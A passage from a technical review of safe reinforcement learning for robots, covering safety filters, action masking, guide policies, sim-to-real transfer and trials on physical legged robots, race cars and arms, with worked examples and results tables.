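Most of the agents in the experiments above began with no information about what was dangerous, and learning theory implies that such an agent cannot avoid every violation. When researchers supply some of that information in advance, violations in simulation fall, sometimes to zero, so ignorance was part of the reason for them. How the agent uses the information also matters, because agents that merely start from a safe policy can still exceed the limit.

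### How an action filter works

An action filter is a component outside the policy that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes one design, the model predictive safety filter. After the policy proposes an action, the filter uses a model of how the robot moves to look for a short plan that begins with this action, stays within the constraints and ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If there is such a plan, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the filter finds the smallest change to the action that makes a safe plan possible. The robot takes only the first action of the plan, and the filter repeats the check at the next step.

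Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second. It can brake at up to 0.5 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop, and it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. At 1.1 metres from the wall, the policy proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². The robot would then be just under 1 metre away at 1.05 m/s and would need 1.10 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action. The nearest safe action is to hold the current speed, which leaves exactly the 1 metre the robot needs to stop. From the next step on, the filter applies full braking.

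A filter that checked only the robot's next position would have allowed the acceleration, since the robot would still have been almost a metre from the wall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues criticise some earlier "safety layers" for checking only one step ahead.

The example also shows how much the filter depends on its model. If the brakes actually slow the robot at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. A filter can plan for a range of braking strengths, but then it has to brake earlier, and the range must include the true value.

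Because the filter works from the first step, even a policy with random weights can train safely, provided the episode doesn't start in a state where a violation is unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s toward a wall 0.9 metres away has broken no constraint, but no action can prevent the collision. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw starting states at random until the filter finds a safe plan from one of them. They also subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, so the agent can learn from unsafe proposals that the robot never carried out. They report that a simulated quadrotor drone trained with a filter had no violations during training and needed less experience to learn.

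### A known model of the dynamics

Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter called ISSA in Safety Gym. It scores each state with a safety index,

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance is growing, and σ, $n$ and $k$ are positive constants. The index is high when the robot is close to an obstacle or approaching it fast. In the main experiments, an action passed if it left the index at or below zero or, when the index was already positive, did not raise it.

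If the proposed action fails, ISSA tries changes in several random directions, doubling their size until one passes, and then narrows down the boundary between passing and failing. It tests each candidate by running the Safety Gym simulator one step ahead and then restoring the earlier state. Zhao, He and colleagues call the method model-free because it needs no equations of motion, but it does need a source of correct next states, which here was the simulated world itself.

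They trained the Point robot with PPO plus ISSA on eight tasks, using five random seeds for each. They compared this with plain PPO, CPO and PPO with a multiplier (both with a cost limit of zero), and PPO with an older safety layer that relies on a learned linear model. The table shows four of the tasks. All figures are relative to plain PPO, which scores 1, and the cost rates cover all of training.

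| Task | Cost rate: multiplier | Cost rate: CPO | Cost rate: learned linear layer | Cost rate: ISSA | Reward: ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, one small hazard | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Reach goals, four larger hazards | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reach goals, four larger pillars | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Push a box, four larger hazards | 0.75 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.73 |

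ISSA never violated a safety constraint during training on any of the eight tasks. On the pushing task, it earned 27% less reward than PPO. The multiplier method earned 28% less and CPO 24% less, and both still entered hazards. Avoiding the hazards probably makes the task harder for any method, so ISSA's lower reward does not show that its filter blocked useful exploration.

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), who all also worked on ISSA, point out in *AutoCost* that ISSA needs a perfect model for its one-step prediction. They add that the models or prior knowledge such safeguards usually need are unrealistic in practice. The ISSA experiments include one test of a flawed prediction, on a toy robot that acted every 0.01 seconds. When the filter calculated for a step a thousand times shorter, the safety index fell at first and then jumped to a large positive value. The ISSA researchers leave errors in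 learned models to future work.

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) compared a task with a perfect model and one with an approximate model. In the first, a simulated seven-joint arm had to reach a target pose among up to 20 obstacles, and any violation ended the episode. The model could check each movement exactly, and standing still was always safe. PPO with a filter that replaced every unsafe action with standing still had no violations, but it struggled to learn anything at first. Theile and colleagues presume this was because the filter was replacing most of its actions.

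The paper's own method, action mapping, avoids this problem by training in two stages. A first network is trained against the model until it can turn almost any input into a feasible action. A second network then learns the task by choosing inputs for the first, so most of the resulting actions are feasible from the start. Action mapping alone still caused some violations, but with standing still as a fallback it caused none and performed best of all the methods tested.

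The second task was to steer a simulated aircraft that flew at constant speed, so it could not stay safe by doing nothing. The approximate model checked 64 points along each planned curve and looked about two steps ahead. Plain SAC, which had no model, ended every episode with a violation. SAC with a multiplier was slightly safer but did not learn the task. Action mapping performed best and had the fewest violations, but it did not eliminate them.

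Theile and colleagues also varied the number of points that the model checked. With four points, action mapping performed only slightly better than plain SAC. Performance improved as they added points and levelled off at about 32. This is some of the most direct evidence that the learner's lack of knowledge contributes to failure, because only the accuracy of the knowledge changed. Each setting had three runs, so the exact number at which performance levelled off is uncertain.

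### Learned models and safety predictors

The ISSA comparison included a learned linear layer. Like ISSA, it checks each action and corrects the unsafe ones, but it predicts cost with a linear model fitted to data collected beforehand. Its cost rate was higher than that of unprotected PPO on five of the eight tasks, so adding a filter is not enough to reduce violations.

Zhao, He and colleagues give two reasons for the layer's failure. The simulated robots move in highly nonlinear ways, which makes the linear prediction inaccurate. The layer also tests actions against the task's own cost function, and there may be no action that lowers this cost in time. In an unsafe state they picked at random, no action passed when scored by distance alone, but some passed when the score included the speed of approach. The comparison therefore reflects both a poor model and a poor test.

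Another difficulty is that predictors that learn alongside the policy need examples of danger. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy with a safety index that rises quickly for dangerous actions. They report zero violations in all their simulated environments, but only for the converged policy.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how sensitive a learned filter can be to its design. In one of its tasks, a cart has to reach a goal while balancing a pole. The filter never became reliable when it learned its restrictions on actions directly, but a more compact description of them solved this. Without a training term that discouraged unnecessary restrictions, the filter still protected the cart, but control was worse.

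Researchers can also supply information through the cost function. He et al. assigned a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard, instead of only to entering one. CPO then quickly reached a policy with no violations, but its reward suffered. PPO with a multiplier ended up with almost no violations and earned good reward. This suggests that agents lack information partly because the usual cost is zero until something has gone wrong. The added costs do not make training safe, because an untrained policy still has to incur them before it can respond to them.

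### A guide trained where mistakes are harmless

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a trained policy. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, first trained a guide policy in a controlled setting, where violations did no harm. The guide received the safety costs but no information about the later task. It was rewarded for moving around, so that it learned to explore widely while staying within the cost limit.

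A second policy, the student, then learned the real task. In the more successful version of the method, the student controlled the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide took over for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe step. The student also earned extra reward for acting like the guide. The weight on this reward rose when the student was unsafe and fell when it was safe.

The three tasks used Safety Gym robots and had between one and eight hazards, in fixed or random layouts. Each experiment used ten seeds. CPO and SAC with a multiplier, both learning from scratch, exceeded the limit early in training on the two simpler tasks and never became safe on the hardest. The guided agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. Only one other method did so, and it used an expert that had already trained on the target task.

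Yang, Simão and colleagues also gave CPO and SAC a safe starting policy by pretraining them on the same kind of exploration task. The starting policy in the CRAX transfer trials was unsafe, but here even a safe one made the agents no safer in the new task, and may have made them less safe. The researchers suggest that these agents had trouble adapting to a new reward. Nothing preserves the safe behaviour as their weights change.

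Two further variants separated the guide's knowledge from its control of the robot. When only the student acted, it violated the limit early in training, even though it still earned extra reward for imitating the guide. The robot was safe when only the guide acted, but the student failed to learn a safe policy that solved the task well. Another version, which gradually reduced the guide's share of control regardless of what the student was doing, failed to stay safe on the harder tasks.

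The guide takes over only after an unsafe step, so it cannot prevent the first one. The method therefore suits a limit on average cost but not a limit on every step. It also assumes that the guide's cost is the same in both settings. If hazards behave differently in the real task, the guide may steer the robot into them.

### Rules about which actions are allowed

If an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, a designer can simply remove the forbidden ones. This is called action masking. Let $m(a)$ be 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. The agent then chooses with probabilities

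$$\pi^{+}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,m(a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,m(a')}.$$

If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

Writing a rule is often easier than recognising when it applies. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent called NSAM on puzzles such as Sudoku, where the same number may not appear twice in a row or column. NSAM was given the rules but had to learn to read the board from raw input, including images of handwritten digits. Its only feedback for this was whether each move had broken a rule. A network turned the input into the most likely legal description of the board, which the agent used to mask its moves.

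Han and colleagues used 16 tasks, covering Sudoku, Sudoku with images, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They ran each task with five seeds and counted the share of training episodes that contained at least one forbidden move. This share was between 0.1% and 6.1% for NSAM, and at least 99.9% on 14 of the 16 tasks for PPO with a multiplier. On five-by-five Sudoku, for example, NSAM broke a rule in 4.3% of episodes, while PPO, with or without a multiplier, did so in all of them.

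NSAM's violation rate was slightly higher early in training, before the network had learned to read the board, and then fell quickly to nearly zero. Because the supplied rules were correct throughout, these early violations came from the knowledge the agent still had to learn, and they provided the data for learning it.

Another experiment shows why the rules helped so much. Han and colleagues trained two methods, NSAM and PPO with a multiplier, on a single forbidden move. The multiplier method became less likely to repeat that move. NSAM became less likely to make that move and three others, because the rules implied that the others were forbidden for the same reason. An agent without the rules might have had to try each of those three to learn that it was forbidden.

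Puzzles are a favourable case because the current board determines whether a move is legal. For a moving robot, as in the wall example, the danger may be several steps ahead. Even on the chessboard, a legal move can lead to a position with no legal moves left, and the masking formula then divides by zero. Han and colleagues leave incorrect rules and rules that involve time to future work.

### Blocked exploration, dependence and uncounted violations

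*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with every action passing through a filter, with no special adjustment for the filter, and still reach the best safe policy. This contradicts what the paper describes as the common view, that strict protection during training interferes with learning and limits how good the final policy can be. If the filter is overcautious, though, no training method can recover the actions it never allows. If the robot near the wall could brake at 0.5 m/s² but its filter assumed 0.4, it would always start braking at 1.25 metres and never learn that it could brake later.

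The experiments support both parts of this claim. The arm that kept standing still learned slowly, while action mapping with the same perfect model learned quickly without violations. In the ISSA experiments, raising the constant $k$ made the filter more cautious and reduced reward. These studies therefore used reward and learning speed to measure reasonably well how much blocking actions hurt performance.

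These studies less often measured whether the learner had come to depend on its protection. A policy trained with a filter may keep proposing dangerous actions because the filter has always corrected them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn of this but do not consider it a problem if the filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps the same learned filter in place, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering it. The main exception is the guide study, in which Yang, Simão and colleagues tested the student alone for 100 episodes after each round of training. The student learned to perform well and safely without the guide. The rival method with the expert had also been safe during training, but its learner failed this test.

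These protections also take computing time. For the simulated arm, correcting each unsafe action to the nearest safe one roughly doubled training time, from 11.6 to 23.5 hours. Action mapping took 16.8 hours, including its first stage. ISSA took an average of 0.46 seconds to find a safe action for the four-legged Doggo when it tested candidates one after another, which is too slow for a robot that has to act many times a second. Testing candidates in parallel would reduce this time.

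The largest omission from the violation totals is the harm done while acquiring the prior knowledge. Yang, Simão and colleagues exclude the guide's training from their results, arguing that one guide can serve many later tasks. In the automated search by He and colleagues for a better cost function, each generation had 50 candidates and two agents were trained on each, so every generation took 100 training runs, none of them required to be safe. If the guide or the cost function had to be obtained by training on a physical robot, the violations during that training would belong in the total.

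## Trials on physical robots: what violations cost and how researchers avoid them

Nearly all the violations described so far happened in simulators, where they did no damage. On a physical robot, a violation can mean a fall, a broken part or an injury, and the robot has to get back into position before it resumes learning. Researchers mostly avoid these consequences by training in simulation. Those who train on the robot itself add protections beyond the constrained algorithm, and few of their trials show how much of the safety comes from the algorithm.

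### What a violation costs on hardware

A fall can break the robot, damage property or injure a bystander, as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues point out in *SafeExplorer* (2026). In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kilograms. Repeated falls can damage its motors, and standing up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode of walking. Falls do more harm to full-size humanoids. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller for them that takes over only when a fall is unavoidable, to limit the damage.

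An agent explores by trying random actions, and the resulting jerky movements wear out the motors even when the robot stays upright and violates no constraint. Ha and colleagues smoothed Minitaur's commands for this reason. A cost function that counts only falls does not include this wear.

Minitaur received about 50 commands per second. At that rate, the step counts from the simulation benchmarks convert as follows.

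| Quantity | Steps | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Car's training run in Safety Gym | 10 million | 56 hours |
| Unsafe steps that the cost limit allows in that run | 250,000 | 83 minutes |
| One training run in CRAX | 500 million | 116 days |

The 83 minutes of unsafe time could include thousands of falls. A 1,000-step episode lasts 20 seconds, and its allowance of 25 unsafe steps lasts half a second. If a walking robot spends half a second beyond its tilt limit each time it falls, it could fall once in each of the 10,000 episodes without any policy exceeding the allowance. At 12 seconds per fall, standing back up would take 33 hours in total.

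These conversions also assume that the robot never stops. Minitaur learned two ways of walking in about 120,000 steps, or 40 minutes of movement, but the training took an hour and a half. At that pace, Car's 10 million steps would take 125 hours.

### Training in simulation and deploying the result

In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) call training on hardware impractical and hazardous, and trained only in simulation. They first compared algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot with a joint speed limit of 6 radians per second. After training, plain PPO broke this limit 533 times per episode. The best constrained method, a version of P3O that puts reward and cost on the same scale, broke it 0.5 times per episode.

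They then used this method to train a policy for a robot with wheels on its legs, and ran the policy on the real machine. The limits were 6 radians per second for joint speed and 75 newton-metres for torque, each about 25% below what the motors could physically do, so a small breach could leave the motors unharmed. For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran a PPO policy trained with fixed penalties for the same limits.

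Both policies broke the speed and torque limits on the real robot. When the robot crossed a block 20 centimetres high, the constrained policy slowed down before stepping off. Its joint speed went over the limit in two short peaks, but its torque stayed within the limit. The PPO policy sped up before the step down and had far more violations.

Because the training was simulated, Lee and colleagues could also weaken the constraints. Enforcing them from the start made the policy settle too early, so they began with a low weight on the constraints and doubled it over about 1,700 rounds. On hardware, that schedule would give the least protection when the policy was least skilled. In *CaT* (2024), which also used a simulated walking robot, the robot always broke some constraint at the start of training, and it never learned to walk when every violation ended the episode.

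Constraints can be useful even when violations during training are acceptable. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used them to train controllers for several legged robots, mainly to reduce the work of choosing and weighting many reward terms.

The main danger of this practice is that the simulator may be wrong. The usual precaution is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many simulations with different physical properties, such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested domain randomization on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines.

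One reason is that the constraint applies to an average over the simulated worlds, while the robot runs in only one real world. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy costs 5 on half of the simulated floors and 45 on the other half. Its average is 25, so it meets the limit in simulation, but on a real floor of the second kind it costs 45. The real world may also differ from every simulated version. As and colleagues prove a bound that, in simplified form, reads

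$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average error in the simulators' predictions of the next state and $L$ measures how sharply future cost can change from one state to another. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of $D$ is $99L$, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

Measuring $D$ requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR tries each action in several simulations and adds a cost when their predictions disagree. This steers the policy away from situations where the simulations are unreliable. With this extra cost, the policies met the limit on both real machines. The Go1 completed every trial without falling, while a rival method designed for inaccurate simulators followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

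Disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for their true error. If every simulated floor is hard and the real one is soft, the simulators' predictions may be similar and all wrong. SPiDR did stay within the limit in one test where the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, so a shared error doesn't always cause a violation. However, there were only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

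### Learning on the robot from scratch

Ha and colleagues trained the Minitaur robot directly with a constrained algorithm, starting from a random network. They used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce limits of 15 degrees on forward and backward tilt and 30 degrees on sideways tilt. The multiplier depends on the average remaining margin, so good steps can offset bad ones. An upright robot has a forward-tilt margin of 15 degrees and one that has pitched forward by 90 degrees has a margin of −75, so five upright steps offset one step spent face down.

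On a flat floor, Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and in the third somebody had to free the robot from a corner twice. An earlier system had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run.

The constraint probably contributed little to that improvement. A hand-designed controller stood Minitaur up after each fall, so it could fall often without anybody touching it. The system also kept the robot inside the training area by choosing whichever policy, forward or backward, would take it towards the centre. The comparison of falls comes from simulation, where the agent fell about 40 times with the constraint and over 100 times without any safety penalty. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to fewer falls than the constraint did. Ha and colleagues prefer the constraint because finding the right penalty would take too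 many training runs on a real robot, the same argument Ray and colleagues made in 2019.

*Gait in Eight* (2025) reports how often a real four-legged robot fell during training. When the network set the target position of each joint directly, the robot reached 0.85 metres per second after 25 minutes of training and 15 falls. When it adjusted a built-in walking rhythm instead, the robot reached 0.3 metres per second after 30 minutes and 38 falls. In another pair of runs, the robot fell 19 times in 19 minutes with direct joint control and 39 times in 17 minutes with the built-in rhythm. The sessions lasted considerably longer than these training times because people had to reset the robot after falls and whenever it reached the edge of the training area. Safety triggers also stopped the robot when its joints came close to their angle limits.

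One fall a minute may be tolerable for a light robot, but a heavy one needs stricter protection. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 and limited its tilt to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Their method, ROGER, sets the weight on cost from how close the robot is to the limit. With a single constraint, the weights are

$$\text{weight on cost} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{estimated tilt}}{\text{tilt limit}}\right)^2\right), \qquad \text{weight on reward} = 1 - \text{weight on cost}.$$

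The share of the weight on cost rises from a quarter at half the tilt limit to all of it at the limit, where the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. This weight starts to rise well before the limit and, unlike a multiplier, doesn't have to build up through violations. The tilt estimate also allows for three standard deviations.

The real B1 learned to walk within an hour without falling, in conditions that included slippery ground and loose gravel. Features other than ROGER also helped. The robot's controller produced a smooth walking rhythm, and its hip joints could not move sideways. Exploration changed the controller's settings once per episode instead of adding noise to every command, and the settings that drove the legs started at zero. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared ROGER with rival methods only in simulation, where a carefully chosen fixed penalty also kept the robot within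 the tilt limit almost always.

Physical support can replace some of this caution. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learns to walk on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it upright. The arm gradually lowers until it supports almost none of the humanoid's weight by the end of training. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the arm, the arm lifts it and training restarts without human help. Researchers can also build robots that withstand errors during training. *The Open Ant* (2026) presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, with the design requirement that random exploration must not damage it.

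### Adapting a pre-trained policy on the robot

Many researchers now combine the two approaches by training a policy in simulation or from demonstrations, then letting it continue learning on the robot under some form of supervision.

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) did this with trotting and jumping on a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. A safety filter monitors the robot's state, and if it predicts too much tilt, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable standing position. The pre-trained network stays frozen, and training changes only a small addition to it. This addition starts with no effect on the robot's behaviour. In a layer that connects 256 inputs to 256 outputs, ordinary training adjusts 65,536 weights, while the smallest version of the addition has $256 + 256 = 512$.

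The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four training runs.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the whole network, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Adjust the whole network, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Adjust only the small addition, with filter | 0 | 2.0 |

The filter alone roughly halved the failures in trotting and cut those in jumping by three quarters. Most of the remaining failures disappeared when learning could change less of the network. In the guide-policy experiments described earlier, agents that started from a safe policy became unsafe as their weights changed, and freezing most of the weights is one way to prevent that. These counts need some caution, though, because the paper's text gives 27 failures, not 17.5, for jumping with the filter. The researchers also used both a second simulator and the real robot but don't say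 which produced the counts.

Recovery policies can also fail. In *SafeExplorer*'s simulations, 8.7% of recovery attempts on a four-legged robot called Ant ended in a fall. The method reduced falls by a factor of 21 to 255 on three simulated robots, provided that a recovery controller was already available. As with the guide policy, falls while training the controller matter too, unless they happen in simulation.

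*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy as the fallback. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the robot takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 15. If the estimate is 8, the total is 23 and the robot goes ahead. If the estimate is 12, the total would be 27, so the cautious policy takes over.

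Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps every episode's policy within the expected-cost limit with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in the real world, that the designer knows how smoothly the robot's motion and costs vary, and that the algorithm's uncertainty estimates are correct. The first assumption is hard to meet. *SPiDR* reports that policies that were safe in simulation broke the limit on real machines. Wendl and colleagues cite *SPiDR* as one way to train a policy that is cautious enough.

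SOOPER controlled a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing 60 actions per second. It started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Over five training runs, the car earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average safety cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is among the clearest evidence that a robot can improve on hardware without violating constraints during training. However, the published curves average the five runs, so one run could have briefly exceeded the limit. The trials on the real car did not compare SOOPER with other methods. In simulation, other methods that started from the same cautious policies sometimes exceeded the limit, which suggests that falling back on the cautious policy helps SOOPER stay within it.

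The supervisor of a robot arm is often a person. In HIL-SERL, an operator corrects the arm's movements while it learns. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) also gives the operator an emergency reset for dangers that a correction can't fix. *Training in Deployment* (2026) extends the idea to robots that keep learning while in use. A person can take over at any time, and the robot switches to an updated policy only between episodes. The paper also describes RoboPocket, which shows people the robot's planned movements in augmented reality so they can correct a movement before the robot makes it.

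Supervising robots takes a lot of human attention, so some researchers try to automate it. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when exploration is not making progress and steer the arm back to a more promising position. It reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains this model while the robot learns, but still lets a human override it for safety.

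Human interventions can fall without a fall in violations, because operators in these studies often step in when the arm is wasting time and may miss a dangerous movement. At 50 steps per second, a robot takes 25 more actions before a person who needs half a second to react can stop it. That delay may be acceptable for a slow arm handling small objects, but not for a running robot.

### Small trials and missing comparisons

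The table lists the trials on walking and driving robots. Their results can't be used to rank the methods, because the trials measured safety in such different ways.

| Robot | What the limit covered | Learning on the robot | Outcome | Added protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled-legged robot | Joint speed and torque | None | Both limits broken at times | Limits 25% below the motors' capacity |
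| Race car and Unitree Go1, with SPiDR | Total cost | None | Limits met | Extra cost where simulators disagree |
| Minitaur on a flat floor | Body tilt | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets in three runs | Stand-up controller, smoothed commands |
| Quadruped in *Gait in Eight* | Joint angles | 17 to 30 minutes | 15 to 39 falls per run | Safety triggers, manual resets |
| Unitree B1 | Body tilt | Under an hour | No falls | Built-in rhythm, restricted hip joints |
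| Unitree Go2 | Body tilt | Up to an hour | 0 to 2 failures on average, possibly in simulation | Recovery policy, mostly frozen network |
| Race car, with SOOPER | Total cost | Five training runs | Average cost within the limit | Cautious fallback policy |

A few clean training runs, like a few clean episodes, are weak evidence about rare accidents. Even if each run had a 45% chance of a serious accident, five runs in a row would finish without one about 5% of the time. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a trial in which the robot broke, although readers can't check that from these papers.

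When a robot learns without damage using a constrained algorithm, a stand-up controller and smoothed commands, researchers can tell what the constraint contributed only by training a second robot without it. Ha and colleagues ran their comparisons in simulation because they could do so without damaging the robot. The clearest comparisons of safety on real machines come from Lee and colleagues and from As and colleagues. Both groups trained every policy in simulation, so their trials are evidence about finished policies, not about violations during training. The studies of robot arms compare methods on hardware, but *UniIntervene++*, for example, measures success and human effort, not violations of a cost limit.

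### Whether training in simulation is enough

Ray and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that unsafe exploration in a simulator is usually not a concern. Simulation is also much faster. A robot moving continuously at 50 steps per second would need 46 days to complete the 200 million steps for which As and colleagues trained PPO in under an hour on one graphics processor. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of steps, or months on a real robot. At 50 steps per second, 50 million steps would take about 12 days, which is still long enough for repeated falls to ruin many robots. Training would take months only if the robot ran more slowly or stopped often for falls and repairs.

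A policy that meets a limit in simulation may still violate it on the real robot. Lee and colleagues saw breaches of joint speed and torque limits, and As and colleagues saw large violations on two machines. These are problems with the finished policy, and a method that kept every policy feasible during simulated training would still have them, because the simulator would have been just as wrong about each policy. Wider margins and SPiDR's extra cost address the mismatch directly. Safe exploration becomes relevant only if the robot then has to correct the policy by learning on hardware, as the race car did.

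The other reason to train on physical robots is that some settings are too hard to simulate. Ha and colleagues trained Minitaur on a memory-foam mattress and on rubber doormats full of crevices, whose materials and fine details are hard to model. A policy trained on a flat floor could not walk on either. Learning took 5.5 hours on the mattress and 4.5 on the doormats, and people had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times, mostly because the training area was smaller. Simulators can also reward physically impossible behaviour. In early experiments for *The Open Ant*, a policy earned high reward in simulation with a movement the real robot could not reproduce.

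These cases show that learning on hardware can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, though a better simulator might make it unnecessary in some of them. Ray and colleagues were most concerned about human contact. A simulator would need to predict how people move and react around a robot, and mistakes could injure them. The trials above did not test this case, since they involved floors, obstacles and objects, with people present mainly as operators.

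Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that such difficulties would cause a shift towards training directly in the real world. This has not happened for walking robots, since nearly all modern locomotion research trains policies in simulation before transferring them to hardware, according to the 2025 work on two-legged robots. But walking is not a fair test of the prediction, which was mainly about interaction with people and very complex systems.

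Robot arms fit the prediction better. The tasks in *UniIntervene++* include fitting parts together and handling soft objects, where small errors in simulated contact can matter a great deal, and the robots learn these tasks on hardware. But *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) says that expensive data and safety risks still severely limit learning on real robots. Robots trained this way in 2026 usually start with demonstrations or a trained policy and have a person ready to take over. Ray and colleagues had expected real-world training to make safe exploration a central problem for learning algorithms, but in these trials much of the responsibility for safety has gone to the operator.
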